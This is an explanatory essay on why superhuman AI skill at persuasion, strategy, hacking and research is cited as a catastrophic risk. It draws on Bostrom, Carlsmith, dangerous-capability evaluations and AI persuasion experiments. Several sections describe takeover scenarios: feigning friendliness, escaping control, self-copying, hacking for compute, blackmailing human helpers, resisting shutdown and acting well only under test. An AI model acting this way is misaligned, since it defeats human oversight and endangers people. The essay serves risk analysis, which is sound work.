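# Superhuman AI in persuasion, strategy, hacking and research: why these abilities are cited as grounds for catastrophic concern

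## Which abilities are singled out, and what would count as superhuman?

People who argue that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually point to four abilities: persuading people, planning strategically against opponents, breaking into computers, and doing scientific research. "Catastrophe" here means deaths or damage on a mass scale, or a lasting loss of human control over the future. They argue that an AI system better than people at these things could gather money, computing power and allies, and that people might be unable to stop it if its aims clashed with those of its makers. They also argue that the same abilities could help someone who wants to kill on a large scale.

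Writers have meant very different things by "better than people." Between 2014 and 2023, the list of abilities changed little, but the level of skill writers required fell considerably.

### Where the list comes from

The best-known early version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose sixth chapter names six "cognitive superpowers". Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out what each was supposed to do for an AI that wanted to take control of the world:

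- Intelligence amplification, to make itself smarter.
- Strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation, to escape human control, win support and steer what people do.
- Hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and also to escape.
- Technology research, to create military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, to earn money that it could spend on the takeover.

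Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if the AI substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so being the best hacker alive would not be enough. He did not assume that an AI would start with all six superpowers. One that was strong at AI research might build the social skills it lacked.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later set a much lower bar. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. The system need not be good at all of them, and it can consist of many smaller systems that together more or less fully automate the tasks. Carlsmith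 kept the bar low because he wanted a condition that a system must meet before its pursuit of power is worth worrying about. He accepts that some systems will meet it without being much of a threat, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test new models for nine dangerous capabilities. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. Most of the nine are recognisable from the earlier lists. Two less familiar ones are "situational awareness", meaning that a model can identify what it is and tell a test from real use, and "self-proliferation", meaning that it can break out of its local environment and keep itself running elsewhere. Under the proposal, a worrying result could delay a training run or stop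 a release.

Some of this testing had already begun. ARC Evals, a group at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. Google DeepMind was working on a game called "Make-me-say", in which a model has to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

Sorted under the four headings, the lists line up fairly well:

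| | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception |
| Strategy | Strategizing | Business, military and political strategy | Political strategy; long-horizon planning |
| Hacking | Hacking | Hacking | Cyber-offence |
| Research | Technology research; intelligence amplification | Scientific research; engineering | AI development; weapons acquisition |
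| Other | Economic productivity | | Situational awareness; self-proliferation |
| How good? | Better than the rest of civilisation combined | Better than the best humans | No comparison with humans required |

They differ in the last row. Shevlane and colleagues count a model as having a dangerous capability if it can, for instance, find and exploit software flaws or give someone usable instructions for building a biological weapon, even if a human expert could do better.

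### Why these abilities and not others

None of the three lists includes translation or chess, although AI systems are very good at both. Winning a chess game does little to help a program do anything else, but a successful hacker gets money, passwords and the use of other people's computers, all of which help with whatever the hacker wants to do next. Such resources are close to what Carlsmith means by power, the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different goals. Shevlane and colleagues chose most of the abilities on their list because they are useful for exerting influence or threatening security, and some because they would help an AI system evade human oversight. They left out abilities useful for nearly everything, such as browsing the internet and understanding text.

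A self-proliferating model could turn one kind of asset into another. It could earn money from online piecework or ransomware, use the money to rent cloud computers, and run more AI systems on them.

The four abilities also require little or no physical action. A system can argue with someone, draw up a plan or break into a server entirely through a computer. Research is a partial exception, since laboratory work needs hands, but the system could hire people or find willing helpers. Shevlane and colleagues note that users, crowdworkers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that a model lacks.

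A list of abilities chosen for the power they confer differs from a list meant to capture general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the second kind. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems from 0% to 100% against that standard. A system could have big gaps on this measure and still be an outstanding hacker, so the argument about risk can apply to systems that fall short of AGI.

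In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a man to the gap between a man and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Carlsmith concedes a similar point, that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happened to them.

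Carlsmith avoids part of the objection by starting from tasks that confer power. But someone still has to judge which tasks those are, so the disputed question becomes part of the definition. He admits that the answer can shift dramatically as society and technology change. For example, if AI-assisted defenders fixed most software flaws before attackers could exploit them, brilliant hacking would confer less power.

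Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) centres on the step from capability to power. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that power has to follow. They would rather stop capable systems from acquiring power than rely on making powerful systems well-behaved.

### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot waits for a question and answers it in text, so it is hard to picture one seizing control of anything. An agent is typically the same kind of model with a program wrapped around it, which developers call a scaffold. The scaffold lets the model use tools such as a browser or a command line, and feeds back the results so that the model can choose its next step. This can go on for many steps without a person in between.

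*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a harmless use of an AI agent. A forecasting agent from the company FutureSearch had to estimate how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it answered 7%. A similar system with a command line and the goal of getting into a company's network would be a hacking agent.

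Carlsmith focuses on agents because an ability has no effect until someone or something directs it at a goal. He therefore adds two properties to advanced capability. "Agentic planning" means that the system makes and carries out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. "Strategic awareness" means that this model is broad enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answer in its plans.

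He calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware), and his six-premise argument for catastrophe is about such systems. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, counts as a planner but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not by itself make a language model a planner, because the model may not be choosing its words to achieve any objective.

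### Better than whom?

It is easy to say "superhuman" and leave out the comparison. At least four are in use.

The lowest bar is the typical person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this bar for AGI, comparing it with the median human on most cognitive tasks. The bar works badly for specialised skills. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo points out that laypeople have so little experience of most tasks that beating "most humans" at coding or chess is neither well defined nor very relevant.

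The next bar is outperforming the best expert, which is the one Carlsmith uses. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises a scale by Morris and colleagues that also sets "superhuman" at this level. On that scale, a system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than 50% of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman only if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo is therefore superhuman at Go but below competent at every other task.

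Outperforming a team of experts with good tools is a harder test. Such a team is probably the most relevant opponent for an AI system trying to escape control, since the people defending a bank or a data centre work in teams and use software. But better tools keep raising the bar, so Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to the technology of 2010. Their artificial superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology. Without such a limit, people could in theory always match a superintelligence by building one and using it. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI.

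The highest bar is outperforming all of civilisation, as in Bostrom's superpowers. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a system far above human level would still be limited by physics and the difficulty of computation.

A recent forecasting result shows how much the choice matters. Shevlane and colleagues list high scores in forecasting competitions on global affairs as one sign of political skill. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. The contest had hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth.

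This easily passes when the comparison is with the typical person, but less clearly when it is with the best expert. The winner beat every human who entered, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had already cautioned that such tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. The same essay reports that on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters by July, which is short of superhuman. Metaculus (2026) compares AI models separately with its general community and with its professional forecasters, and in February the professionals were still ahead.

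The Cup also did not test the winner against an expert team with tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had most in mind when they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, treats their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The Cup is some evidence against them, but I don't think a contest among individual entrants settles the matter. Beating each of the other entrants also falls far short of the all-of-civilisation standard, which requires beating everything humanity could do together.

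### Two kinds of harm, and two things to measure

Which bar matters depends on whether the harm comes from misuse or loss of control. In misuse, people intend the harm and an AI system helps them cause it. The system only has to make a malicious person more capable than they would otherwise be, which it might do while remaining worse than the best experts. In loss of control, people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. The higher bars matter more here because the system has to overcome people who are trying to stop it.

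The usual explanation for how people might lose control of an AI system is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Most misalignment would not be catastrophic. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and will not try to keep that power when people intervene. A system that does seek power would resist intervention, unlike nuclear contamination, which he notes is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

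Shevlane and colleagues cover both misuse and misalignment. They consider harm "extreme" if it is roughly on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption comparable to a war between states. To assess the risk, they separate a model's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do). If a model breaks into a hospital's network when a tester asks it to, the test shows that the model is capable of this, but not whether it would ever do so unasked.

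Propensity is harder to measure than capability. A model's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down tells us little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. Partly for this reason, Shevlane and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb, which is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned.

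Capability tests can mislead too, usually by making a model look weaker than it is. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers have not yet found how to elicit it.

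## How would these abilities let an AI system overpower people?

A model that does well in tests of hacking and persuasion is still far from overpowering anyone. Bostrom and Carlsmith each tried to explain how a system could get from one to the other. Bostrom described a scenario in which a single AI system takes over the world. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each, so readers who disagree can identify the premise they reject.

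### Bostrom's scenario in four phases

*Superintelligence 8* summarises the story roughly like this:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", an early system that can help improve its own design. It becomes steadily more useful to them in that work.
2. The system becomes the main force behind its own improvement. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a run of ever faster AI progress, during which the system perhaps picks up whichever of the six superpowers it lacked.
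3. The system prepares in secret. It works out a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes from human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset so that nobody can oppose it.

The story is persuasive mostly because of the second phase. Once a system is more capable than everyone else combined, its choice of plan hardly matters. Without that jump, the third phase looks much harder, because the system would be hiding from people who have AI systems of similar ability to help them look. Whether AI research can speed itself up that much is a separate question.

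Bostrom also asked how much ability an AI would need if it had no opponents. He thought that a "wise singleton", an unopposed agent that is patient and careful about risks to its own survival, could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence, or with a few strong, narrow skills. On Earth, however, an AI system would have billions of potential opponents, and the argument is mostly about whether they could stop it.

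Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without very fast progress, self-improvement or one actor far in the lead, though each would affect the risk. He also thinks people could lose power to many AI systems of similar ability that compete and cooperate with one another, much as chimpanzees have no power in a world that no single human rules. He would consider the human position "tenuous" if nearly all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and driving most scientific, technological and economic growth.

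### How one ability can supply another

A system with one outstanding ability might use it to gain the others, or substitutes for them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes the main routes, and Carlsmith points out limits on many of them.

Hacking is, in theory, the quickest route. It could give an AI system money, computing power and control of automated machinery. With more computing power, the system could run faster or train new AI systems with skills it lacks. But an attack would have to get past the defences in place at the time, which AI tools may have strengthened. Other people will also want the same computers, and making more chips is slow and conspicuous because a chip factory costs billions of dollars.

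An AI system could also make money by investing or selling services. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about an AI that only trades shares but trades so well that it ends up with a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before allowing that. More generally, an AI system would find it hard to hide wealth on that scale, and other people control the institutions that give that wealth its value.

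Persuasion would let an AI system recruit human helpers, who can do physical work and have bank accounts and legal identities. Carlsmith lists several ways to recruit them, including wages, promises of health or power, moral and ideological appeals, and blackmail. Some of these helpers might not know they are working for an AI. On a larger scale, a system could lobby against monitoring rules, back a political candidate, or steer researchers towards technology that it could use later.

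An AI system could use research to develop better computers, manufacturing methods or weapons. This depends heavily on the other abilities, because a system without robots would need a laboratory and people to work in it, and would have to explain the laboratory's purpose. Physical experiments also take time.

Strategic skill would help the system act in the right order. For example, stealing a large sum before it had a safe copy of itself somewhere else would alert people who could still shut it down. A good strategist might also avoid open conflict for a long time. Carlsmith thinks that an AI system could gain much of its power peacefully, by providing goods and services that people want. He expects violence, if it comes, to be a means to something else. The system could turn to violence without hating people if they were obstructing its goal.

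Copies of one system might also work together better than human groups do, since they could share information much more effectively. That would help with all of these routes.

The four abilities reinforce one another, but each time a system uses one to make up for weakness in another, someone may notice. A bank may query a transfer, or a contractor may wonder who the client is. A system that is brilliant in one area and mediocre in the rest would have to escape notice many times, which is a reason to worry more about systems that are strong in several areas at once.

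### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the period up to 2070 and concerns APS systems, which have advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. He estimates each probability assuming that the premises above it are true, so he can multiply them.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
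| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
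| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An "existential catastrophe" is loosely defined as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Extinction would be one, and so would a future in which people survive but have no control over what happens to them.

Carlsmith assigns his lowest probabilities to the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects that making an AI system safe in every possible situation would be very hard, but he is much less sure that it would be hard to make one safe enough for the situations it will actually encounter. Developers can limit what a system can do, monitor it, and refuse to release it if it fails their tests.

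On the fifth, he stresses that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the defeat of humanity. People might well correct course after damage on that scale. But he also thinks the outlook would be dire if things had already gone that badly.

He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. When he put in his lowest and highest plausible values, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also notes that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI, which may bias his estimate upwards. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises.

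A common objection to this sort of calculation is that using many premises makes the result too low, because people hesitate to call any premise even 95% likely. Carlsmith tested this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this doesn't remove the bias, since he already had the longer version in mind. The six-premise figure is a lower bound for catastrophes of this type, because some could happen even if one of the premises were false, and it doesn't include misuse.

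AI has advanced quickly since 2021, and a reader today might put the first premise close to 100%. With the other numbers unchanged, that would raise the total only to about 8%. Treating the second premise as certain too would raise it to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether developers can make these systems safe and whether people can stop the ones that go wrong. But the other numbers might also change. When Carlsmith judged how hard safety would be, he took into account that researchers had 50 years to work on it, and they will have had much less time if the systems arrive much earlier.

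### Motive, access and time

A system with these abilities could overpower people only if it sought power, it started from a position where it could get some, and people failed to stop it in time. Tests of ability provide little evidence about any of these conditions.

#### Why would it seek power?

Carlsmith relies on instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something because it helps you get something else. An AI system with the goal of proving theorems would prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody turned it off. So a system that plans well might seek resources and resist shutdown even if nobody gave it those aims. But this applies only to systems that pursue goals, and the strength of the incentive depends on what the goals are and how far ahead the system plans.

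The evidence for this was thin when Rose Hadshar reviewed it in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). She did find plenty of evidence of "specification gaming", in which a system follows its instructions literally but not as intended. For example, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points. Hadshar also cites an experiment in which more capable agents strayed further from what their designers had intended, sometimes suddenly.

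That falls far short of seeking power over people. Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments that some systems would seek such power, but no public example at the time of a misaligned system doing so, and called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The review drew partly on interviews with six AI researchers, all of whom already worked on existential risk, so it offers little evidence of what sceptical researchers would have said. It also predates today's AI agents.

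Ernest Davis thought that an AI's motives would be fairly easy to control. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, he argued that a master manipulator would need to understand what people consider moral. He asked what the technical difficulty would be in getting a system that understands morality to behave morally. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

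*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) is a reply to Davis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. It argues that an AI system could understand human motives without sharing them, just as a person can understand a stranger's. This seems right, but it shows only that moral knowledge is not enough to make an AI system behave morally. It leaves open how hard it would be to make the system act on that knowledge.

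Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical objection in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips if it took the order literally. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with decisions that could end the world.

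This works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that behaves properly while people are watching and differently once it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it an engineering problem, and say developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. Carlsmith is less confident, because a more capable system would be better at predicting what its testers are looking for.

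#### What could it reach?

A system that can only answer questions in a chat window could do much less with these abilities than one that runs a company's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access it needs for its task. Davis similarly wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons. He would also fit every AI system with an off switch that it can't reach. In a robot, this could be a hidden device that cuts the power when it receives a signal.

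Davis's off switch works if the AI system is in one place, but it could be useless a few days later if the system has spread. Carlsmith compares two cases. In one, a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In the other, the system has already hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. Getting rid of every copy might then require something as drastic as shutting down the internet.

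Writers worry about hacking in particular partly because least privilege limits only the access that people grant to an AI system, and hacking could let the system gain access without permission.

#### Would people stop it in time?

Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to make early, clumsy attempts to seek power, which he calls "warning shots". These systems are worse at judging what they can get away with, so people are likely to catch them. After a bad enough incident, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or agree on bans. He cites human cloning and the decline of nuclear power in countries such as the United States as cases where people held back from a technology they could have used more.

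But he gives several reasons why warnings might not be enough. Developers might patch the behaviour without fixing its cause. For example, training that punishes a model for lying could teach it to avoid only the lies that its trainers can detect. Warnings might also become rarer as systems get better at avoiding detection, which people could easily mistake for progress. And some companies or governments might continue anyway because they hope for profit or fear a rival, which would put pressure on more careful ones to do the same.

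He compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. He accepts that the analogy is imperfect, since harm from an AI system could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. Those differences would make it easier to act, but an AI system could also make it harder by persuading people that there is no danger.

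### The elephant and the mouse

Davis asked about the elephant and the mouse to question whether power grows in step with intelligence. He adds that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without producing anything like human power, so the link between intelligence and power can't be simple.

Davis also objects that Bostrom's equations treat intelligence as a single quantity, although nobody has a useful way to measure it across species. And Bostrom seems to him to treat a very intelligent system as almost omnipotent, able to outwit eight billion people who object to being enslaved.

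MIRI replied that Bostrom had claimed less than this and had called the single quantity a simplification. It also argued that an AI would not have to be omnipotent to win, just as humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though there is a lot humans can't do.

MIRI then turned to speed. Transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire, so a millionfold speedup over the human brain is physically possible. A community of AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 in a day. Davis had written that running faster only saves time, since a slower machine can do the same things if given long enough. MIRI worried about that saved time, because an opponent with a thousand years to prepare has a large advantage over someone with a morning, even if that person could have thought of everything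 too.

The millionfold figure describes what physics allows, not how fast any actual AI system can do useful research. Thinking is also only part of the work. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, building it might take long enough to matter more than the speed of thought, and people would find it easier to keep watch. The same goes for plans that need a politician to win an election or a bacterium to grow. A speed advantage would probably matter most in hacking and software research, where the system can test ideas entirely on a computer.

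Davis is right that nobody can infer an AI system's power from its intelligence. But we can't use his comparison to predict how an advanced AI would fare, because the elephant's larger brain doesn't give it abilities that such an AI could have, such as writing software, hiring people and copying itself.

### Is a person with AI the right comparison?

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the comparison between species. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that people today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of knowledge and technology. On this view, AI is one more technology that makes people more capable, and a rogue AI system would face people who have AI of their own.

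Some readers of Bostrom had the same argument years earlier, in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*. One suggested that humans 20,000 years ago were closer in ability to chimpanzees than to modern people with the internet. Another answered that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both points seem fair. Technology explains most of the growth in human power since then, but something about human minds made that technology possible.

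An AI system might also be able to acquire tools and organisations, which would matter a great deal if these are what make people powerful. Carlsmith notes that non-human agents could form groups and could use and invent technology, and he regards skill at this as one of the main things that would make them formidable.

Chess poses a problem for the idea of a person and an AI working as a team. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player had a computer's help. The human contributed something for a while, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that today the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

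"AI as Normal Technology" argues that chess is unusual because it rewards fast calculation. In the few real tasks that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. In other tasks, the paper argues, trained people are probably close to the limit of possible performance because the world is partly random. It makes specific predictions about two such tasks, forecasting and persuasion.

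Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that there was no reason evolution on the African savannah would have brought people to that limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, since they meant people with modern training, data and tools, including AI, and those people keep getting better. This makes their claim more plausible but harder to test, because a team using AI would still count as human even if the AI did nearly all the work.

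The comparison also assumes that people's AI systems will help them. If every leading system had the same hidden flaw because developers trained them all in similar ways, the people defending a network would be relying on assistants that might not help them against another AI system. Carlsmith expects that trustworthy AI could do a lot for defenders, but he worries that it might cost more or perform worse than riskier AI. Defenders who insisted on it could then fall behind.

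Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is probably that many of the limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Greater intelligence doesn't give a system permission to run a hospital or move a company's money. After automated trading contributed to the stock market "Flash Crash" of 2010, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, and these apply no matter how good a trading program is.

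As the words "and should be" imply, some of these limits exist already and others are ones that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to put in place. Such limits work best where somebody controls access, as a regulator does with a new medical device. They work less well online, where a system might steal a password or exploit a flaw that nobody has noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is reasonable for a single essay, but armed forces are among the organisations most likely to give an AI system direct access to weapons.

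The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* traces the main disagreement to AI self-improvement. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and to become so capable that present judgements about what it can't do will no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would overcome the external limits. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems do achieve self-improvement.

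Self-improvement could make an AI system much better at getting resources such as a factory or a bank account, though it wouldn't provide them by itself. It would also leave people less time to fix the weakness that let a first attempt succeed. The protection offered by external limits therefore depends on how good AI systems become at persuading people and breaking into computers, which are two of the main ways to get past safeguards.

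## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

Many safeguards depend on a person who can refuse a request, so an AI system that was persuasive enough might get past them by convincing that person to agree. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Developers have since disagreed about how seriously to take this risk. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks its safety policy tracks, while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own policy.

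Altman seems to have been right about one kind of persuasion. In typed conversations about political issues, leading AI systems now change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. There is much less evidence that AI systems could talk officials or engineers into acting against their own interests or duties, as many stories about AI escape and takeover require.

### Early results

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with almost 54,000 participants. Huang and Wang found no difference between AI and human communicators in their effect on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI was slightly less effective at changing people's intentions.

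*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 directly with human debaters. The researchers recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

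GPT-4 with this personal information was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without it, GPT-4 was not detectably more persuasive than a person. The paper concluded that personalised GPT-4 strongly outperformed the ordinary version. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, fixed a calculation error, and the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04). The personalised version still outperformed humans after the correction.

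Other work also suggests that tailoring matters less than many feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages customised for the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### The contest with experts

Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has led several much larger experiments. The human opponents were strongest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which set six AI models against online workers, professional canvassers and elite debaters. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The first version, in June 2026, was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, and the revised title limits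 the claim to text.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control group, in points on the 100-point scale.

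| Persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues seven days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
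| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, and the others pool all three.

Apart from the random workers, the human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to do well. The typical canvasser had held around 10,000 conversations over a career. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four had been world champions, and they chose the ten issues by vote. The tournament winners came from a field of 1,154 people. The best persuader in each of these groups won £1,000, with smaller prizes for the next three. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which rose with how persuasive they were relative to AI.

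Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The best, a coached debater, was still 4 points below AI. This method pulls extreme results towards the group average. A second method, which does not, found only three people who appeared to outperform AI, when chance alone would have produced about 16. However, most people held between 8 and 25 conversations, so the experiments could have missed a rare person who is more persuasive than AI.

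AI also did better with people who initially disagreed with the statement. After talking to AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

For the second experiment, the researchers built a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten the debaters. The debaters could talk to it, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also check what the AI would have said at any point in those conversations. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only about 1 point, which could easily have been chance. The AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

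By the standards people use for "superhuman", this is close to outperforming the best experts, at least in this format, but short of outperforming an expert team with good tools. The debaters had help preparing but argued alone, and they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers set these rules partly to stop the debaters using AI, but the rules also slowed them down. The paper acknowledges that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the results provide little evidence on whether AI could compete with a friend or a trusted colleague.

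### Why AI did better

The AI's average reply had 294 words and began to appear in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that this speed and length let the AI fit more facts into a conversation, and they tested the idea by slowing the AI down.

Some participants in the second experiment talked to a version of AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words at a time. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The restriction also cut AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, but their enjoyment ratings fell only about half as much.

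In the first two experiments, the number of factual claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across groups of people and versions of AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

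Some of this evidence is correlational, and the restriction changed AI's speed and message length as well as the number of claims. It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that would convince a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims.

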